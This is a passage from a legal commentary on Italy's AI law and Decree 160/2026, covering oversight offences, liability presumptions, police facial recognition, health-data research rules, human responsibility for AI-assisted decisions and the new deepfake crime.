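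Decree 160/2026 adds a new crime, Article 437-bis, to the penal code. According to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026), it punishes people who fail to adopt the required safety or human oversight measures for a high-risk system and thereby endanger life or safety. The sentence is one to five years in prison, or two to eight if the danger is to state security. Unlawfully altering a high-risk system carries two to six years, or three to ten where state security is at risk. If "required" refers to the AI Act's measures, prosecutors may rarely be able to use the first offence until those measures start to apply in December 2027.

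The civil rules fill much of the gap in remedies that Finocchiaro pointed out in 2022. Someone harmed by an AI system can now obtain its technical documentation, sue in a court near home and claim directly against the insurer. The court also presumes that a breach of the rules caused the damage, which is often the hardest thing for an outsider to prove. Access to evidence and a presumption of causation were the two main elements of the liability directive that the Commission withdrew, and Italy has in effect revived them. This helps victims, but companies now face rules in Italy that they may not face in France or Germany. Finocchiaro warned about this sort of difference in her submission.

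Her submission and her October column predate the decrees, and her 2026 column on simplification is about EU legislation. She does not assess the new powers, the liability rules or the police provisions in any of the three.

### Real-time biometric identification

The fiercest dispute was over facial recognition. In real-time biometric identification, software compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a database. The AI Act forbids the police to do this in public places, except to look for particular victims or missing persons, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes. A country that wants to use these exceptions must first pass a law with an authorisation procedure. Italy had no such law in March 2026, so its police could use biometric identification only on recorded video, according to the digital rights group Hermes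 Center (2026).

Decree 160/2026 allows real-time use in specified cases, with authorisation from the judicial authority. It also prohibits biometric databases built by mass, untargeted collection from the web. The June draft also set a 15-day limit. De Gregorio told Ruffilli that the permitted purposes were very restrictive, so the conditions limited the risk of mass surveillance. Padella (2026), in *Il Grande Fratello d'Italia*, thought the decree would make mass surveillance easier and called predictive policing the elephant in the room. He also reported informal criticism from Brussels, which carries much less weight than a detailed opinion would.

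De Gregorio and the critics in parliament were partly arguing about different things. De Gregorio was asked about live identification, which the AI Act allows only under strict conditions. Much of the criticism in parliament was about Article 10 of the draft, which let the police use facial recognition on people who had entered certain places or events, after the fact. Opponents wanted parliament to delete the article, or at least to exempt demonstrations. They seem to have lost, because NT+ Diritto's summary of the final decree still includes a provision on video surveillance at places and events with particular needs.

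Their concern is more pressing, partly because of the new EU timetable. The AI Act treats identification from recordings as high-risk but does not ban it. When the police search for a suspect in this way, Article 26(10) requires authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, and it forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. But these safeguards belong to the high-risk rules, which the Digital Omnibus postponed to December 2027. Antigone, an Italian association that campaigns on prisons and criminal justice, argued that the delay made it even more important for Italy not to widen what it tolerates. For the next year, people will have to rely mainly on the decree and on data protection law.

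The decree may also be open to challenge in Italy. The lawyer Francesco Paolo Micozzi examined the draft, *Atto del Governo n. 418* (Governo italiano, 2026), for the Chamber of Deputies. In his *Relazione per l'audizione* (Micozzi, 2026), he distinguished three biometric regimes and concluded that the text did not fully follow the criteria in Law 132/2025, which bind the government under Article 76 of the constitution. If the final text kept those defects, a defendant whom the police had found through facial recognition could ask the judge to refer the decree to the Constitutional Court.

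## Health research, human responsibility and the deepfake offence

In her October column, Finocchiaro counts the rules on health research among the law's most important innovations. They address the difficulty of using patient data lawfully. A hospital may hold thousands of scans ideal for training a diagnostic model, but the GDPR forbids processing health data unless an exception in Article 9(2) applies. The best-known exception is explicit consent, which is hard to get from patients who were scanned twelve years ago and have since moved.

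Article 110 of Italy's privacy code already allows medical researchers to proceed without patients' consent when reaching the patients is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. An ethics committee must approve the research, and the researchers must follow the Garante's safeguards. Until 2024 they also had to consult the Garante beforehand.

### The public-interest basis for health data

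Article 8 of Law 132/2025 relies on another exception, Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR, which allows processing necessary for a substantial public interest under EU or national law, provided that law is proportionate and contains specific safeguards. In Article 8, parliament declared a category of AI research to be of such interest, citing the constitution's articles on health and on the freedom of science. A hospital therefore doesn't have to show that each research project serves the public.

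Public bodies, private non-profit bodies and the IRCCS, Italy's officially recognised research hospitals, can use this basis on their own. A for-profit company can use it only if it works in the health sector and one of those bodies takes part in the project. The research must aim to build AI systems, and the data must be necessary for creating and using databases and base models. The permitted purposes range from diagnosis and drug development to prostheses, public health and the study of human biomechanics, "even outside the health sector" in the wording of the Gazzetta Ufficiale.

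Suppose a medical software company in Modena wants to train a model to find lung tumours, and a public hospital has 80,000 chest scans. Article 8 does not cover the company acting alone, so it sets up a joint research project with the hospital. The hospital removes names, tax codes and other direct identifiers from the scans. It must inform the patients, which it can do with a general notice on its website, but it does not need new consent. The partners then send the Garante their risk assessment, their security measures and the names of any contractors who will handle the data. If the Garante does not block the project within thirty days, training can begin. The Garante can still inspect the project later, stop it or impose a fine.

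The law does not specify how much the hospital has to contribute. A hospital that only hands over its archive might count as a participant, which would make the condition easy to meet. The legal basis also does not cover every later use. If the company later wanted the scans for a product it was developing alone, it would need another legal basis. A second hospital that used the finished model on its own patients would be processing their data for care, under a different GDPR exception.

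### "An opening, not yet a simplification"

Finocchiaro strongly approved of the health research provisions in her May 2025 submission, but she is more guarded in her October column. She still welcomes the public-interest basis, which she thinks will help researchers and patients and make Italy more competitive. However, she calls the provisions "an opening, not yet a simplification" and writes that much remains to be done. The column's headline, which describes the law as "moving towards simplification", is more optimistic than the text.

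She does not list what is missing, but the law has some possible shortcomings. The GDPR requires researchers to consult the data protection authority (in Italy, the Garante) only when a high risk remains after they have taken precautions. Article 8 of the Italian law requires them to notify the Garante of every project and wait thirty days, which restores a milder version of the step that parliament abolished for other medical research in 2024. Anonymisation is another weak point. AGENAS, the national agency for regional health services, may issue guidelines on anonymising data and creating synthetic data after consulting the Garante, but it does not have to. Without guidelines, each hospital must decide for itself when a dataset is anonymous. Finocchiaro later found the EU's own simplification proposal disappointing on this question.

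Article 9 covers the use of health and other personal data in research, with or without AI. It includes special experimental spaces for research, presumably the health sandboxes that Finocchiaro mentions in her column. It contains no detailed rules, but requires the health minister to write them by decree, using the simplest procedures that the GDPR permits, after hearing the Garante, research bodies and health providers. The minister had 120 days, until 7 February 2026. It is unconfirmed whether the decree existed by early December 2026.

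### The patient's side

By contrast, the title of a June 2025 paper by the opposition deputies of Deputati PD lists the security of sensitive data, a term that in Italy traditionally includes health records, among the things the bill lacked.

Removing names does not make a scan anonymous, because a date, an age and a rare disease may be enough to identify someone in a small town. In September 2025 the EU Court held that data of this kind may not count as personal for a recipient who cannot realistically identify anyone, though they remain personal for the organisation that holds the key. The judgment could help the company in Modena as much as Article 8 does. On the day her column appeared, Studio Legale Finocchiaro also posted a piece titled (in translation) "Anonymous data, the EU judges broaden the definition", presumably about this ruling.

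The conditions the Garante set in May 2024 for medical research without consent are stricter than Article 8 in two respects. Researchers must document why they cannot ask patients for consent, which Article 8 does not require, and they must publish their risk assessment, which Article 8 only requires them to send to the Garante. Supporters of Article 8 can reply that the Garante sees every project before it starts and keeps all its powers. This is a real safeguard if the Garante has enough staff to read each file within thirty days.

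The right to object is a harder problem. The GDPR lets people object to the use of their data in research unless the research is necessary for a task in the public interest. Article 8 of the Italian law may take this right away from patients by declaring the research to be of public interest. Yet Article 4 of the same law requires clear information so that users know of their right to object. The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation whose rules on reusing health data mostly apply from March 2029, will give patients an opt-out. A model may work less well for groups whose members often opt out. Still, Italy could have included an opt-out from the start, and the decree under Article 9 would be an obvious place to add one.

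### AI as a tool

Finocchiaro finds one idea throughout the law: AI supports people and does not replace them. A doctor, lawyer or judge may use it under their own supervision and control, and therefore takes responsibility for using it. She writes that AI is "currently" a tool, which leaves open whether the principle will suit later systems. The law applies the idea differently from field to field:

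| Field | What stays with a person | Who has a right to know about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine (Article 7) | The decision on prevention, diagnosis and treatment | The patient |
| Professions (Article 13) | Most of the intellectual work; AI only for supporting tasks | The client |
| Public administration (Article 14) | The decision, and sole responsibility for it | The people affected |
| Courts (Article 15) | Decisions on law, facts, evidence and rulings | No such rule |
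| Copyright (Article 25) | Authorship | No such rule |

Only Article 14 uses the word "responsible". The articles on doctors and judges reserve decisions to them, and Finocchiaro infers that they are responsible for those decisions. The inference is natural, but the Italian word *responsabilità* covers both answering for a decision and paying for the damage it causes, and a person who answers for a decision does not automatically have to pay for the damage.

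Courts had enforced the principle on lawyers before the law existed. In one case described by Il Sole 24 Ore, a party cited nonexistent judgments that an associate of its lawyer had obtained from ChatGPT. The court criticised the failure to check them but ordered no damages for abusive litigation, since the citations only backed up an existing line of defence and the party had not acted in bad faith. On 16 September 2025, the day before the Senate's final vote on the bill, the Court of Turin penalised an AI-assisted appeal made up of abstract and largely irrelevant citations. *Strumenti d’intelligenza artificiale e responsabilità professionale nell’attività forense* (Pacini, 2026), on lawyers' professional liability, also starts from rulings of this kind. The rulings support Finocchiaro's view that the law "reaffirms" a principle. They also show how responsibility can fall on someone other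 than the lawyer, because the client must pay any damages for abusive litigation and then recover them from the lawyer.

Not every lawyer accepts the premise. MediaLaws' *AI… and the legal profession* argues that word processors, databases and phones were tools because lawyers possessed and directed them, and that AI has radically changed the situation. This view has some merit. A lawyer can check in a minute whether a cited judgment exists, but checking whether a system has overlooked the best argument may take as long as doing the research again. Article 13's rule that human work must prevail is hard to apply here, because the law does not specify whether "prevail" refers to hours, importance or something else.

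In public administration the principle comes from case law too. In 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled on software that had assigned newly hired teachers to posts far from the provinces they had requested. It held that people must be able to find out how such an algorithm works and that judges must be able to review it. A second judgment that year added that an algorithm should not be the only basis for a decision. Article 14 puts much of this into statute. Finocchiaro evidently followed the subject, since her firm posted a piece in February 2026 on an administrative court ruling, with a title about leaving room for "human sensitivity" in automated procedures.

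Finocchiaro had taken a position on AI in the courts before the bill. The abstract of Finocchiaro (2024), in *L’intelligenza artificiale nell’ambito giudiziario*, ends by quoting that decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity and decision", which closely resembles a recital of the AI Act. Article 15 of the Italian law follows the same principle. But much of what matters in a court happens around the decision, and the Ministry of Justice makes the rules for using AI in that work. The ministry also authorises the use of AI in the ordinary courts until the AI Act is fully in operation, which the Digital Omnibus has delayed.

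The ministry's own record is a reason for caution. When it replaced the national archive of judgments with a new public database, automatic anonymisation removed dates, legal references and essential facts along with the parties' names. Lawyers who could not read the precedents were worse off in their next cases. In April 2025 the regional administrative court for Lazio ruled against the ministry, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *No to the anonymisation of sentences without human control*. A rule that reserves decisions to judges would not have prevented the damage, because no machine had decided a case. The AI Act treats anonymising judgments as an ancillary task, not as a high-risk use.

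The idea that AI is a tool is hardest to apply in copyright. Article 25 adds the word "human" to the definition of protected works in the 1941 copyright law, and protects a work made with AI if it results from the author's own intellectual work. Finocchiaro compares AI to a paintbrush, borrowing the phrase "paintbrush 3.0" from the musician Jean-Michel Jarre, and writes that the author is always a human being. The comparison fits a composer who generates fifty fragments, discards most of them and rewrites the rest, but someone who types one line and publishes the result has probably done too little to be an author. In that case the output has no author, and anyone may copy it.

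### Who pays for a wrong recommendation

Suppose a radiologist at a public hospital agrees with software that marks a chest scan as clear, and eight months later the patient learns that he has a tumour that was visible on the scan. Under Article 7 the decision was hers, so she can't defend herself by arguing that the software made it, though she won't necessarily have to pay damages.

Compensation depends mainly on a 2017 statute on medical liability, which Law 132/2025 does not amend. The patient can sue the hospital for breach of contract, or sue the radiologist and prove that she was at fault. Suing the hospital is usually easier. If a public hospital pays, money can be recovered from the radiologist only if she acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The position is similar elsewhere in the public sector. The constitution makes the state and public bodies liable alongside their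 officials, so the official's "sole" responsibility under Article 14 is unlikely to relieve the public body of having to pay. Someone harmed by a judge's serious error normally sues the state.

Article 7 also leaves open whether the radiologist was at fault. A careful doctor might reasonably trust a well-tested system on an ambiguous scan, but not when the tumour is obvious. She might also overrule a correct warning. The law protects her freedom to do so, but a court could still ask why she did. If courts treat disagreement with the software as suspicious, doctors will learn that agreeing is safer, and their power to decide will be mostly formal. Doctors could also come to defer to the "non-binding" suggestions they are to receive in their daily work from the national AI platform that Article 10 entrusts to AGENAS. The AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to help users guard against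 relying on them too much. For AI in medical devices, that duty applies only from August 2028.

The software's maker may be liable too. Article 7 requires health AI to be reliable and regularly checked and updated, but does not specify whether the maker or the hospital must do this. A new EU directive on defective products, (EU) 2024/2853, expressly covers software and does not require the victim to prove negligence. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, so older diagnostic software falls under the previous rules, which do not mention software.

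Patients who sue for negligence can invoke the presumption of causation in Decree 160/2026, which does some of what the withdrawn EU liability directive would have done. But if the presumption depends on breaches of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, it may not help the radiologist's patient much before 2028.

Finocchiaro's column does not divide the cost between doctor, hospital and manufacturer. In 2022 she called for a new model of liability for damage caused by AI, which would hardly be necessary if the user always paid. Her sentence about responsibility could still be read as placing all of it on the user, and her firm's site has a January 2026 piece titled "The responsibility of those who use artificial intelligence". The column is more convincing as an account of professional duty than of liability, since a doctor's duty rules out using a machine to avoid responsibility.

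### The deepfake offence

Law 132/2025 treats AI as a tool in criminal law as well. Article 26 adds a crime to the penal code, Article 612-quater, which Finocchiaro credits to her AI commission. She doesn't discuss its wording. Under the text in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, a person commits the crime by passing on, publishing or otherwise spreading images, videos or voices falsified or altered with AI. The victim must not have consented, the material must be capable of deceiving people into thinking it is genuine, and it must cause unjust harm. The penalty is one to five years in prison.

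A man who clones a rival shopkeeper's voice and posts a recording in which she seems to insult her customers has probably committed the crime if she loses business as a result. He has not committed it if he only keeps the recording on his computer, because the offence requires him to spread it. The offence also excludes parodies that nobody could take for real, and so protects satire.

Italy's deepfake offence covers only material that could deceive, which leaves a gap. A fake nude picture captioned as fake deceives no one, but it may humiliate a woman as badly as a convincing one. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to punish the publication of sexual deepfakes when serious harm is likely, and they have until June 2027 to comply. The Italian offence covers voices and non-sexual images, which the directive does not, but it requires actual harm as well as material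 that could deceive. Other crimes, such as defamation, may cover some of the remaining cases, but Italy will probably still need to amend its law.

Prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim. They can act without one if the victim is incapable because of age or illness, if the crime is connected with another that they must prosecute anyway, or if the target is a public authority attacked because of its functions. The last exception is debatable because, although it spares officials from having to complain, it also lets a prosecutor open a case over a video that the targeted minister would rather ignore.

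Article 26 also increases the penalties for existing crimes. Using AI becomes a general aggravating circumstance if it made the means insidious, hindered the victim's or the state's defence, or made the consequences worse. Deceiving someone to interfere with their political rights, such as voting, carries two to six years in prison if the deception uses AI, and rigging a market with AI carries two to seven. Another provision makes it a crime to extract text or data from online works in breach of the copyright exceptions, with or without AI. Those exceptions let research bodies mine works for scientific purposes and let others mine works they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has objected. A company that trains a model on a newspaper's archive despite such an objection risks prosecution as well as a civil claim.
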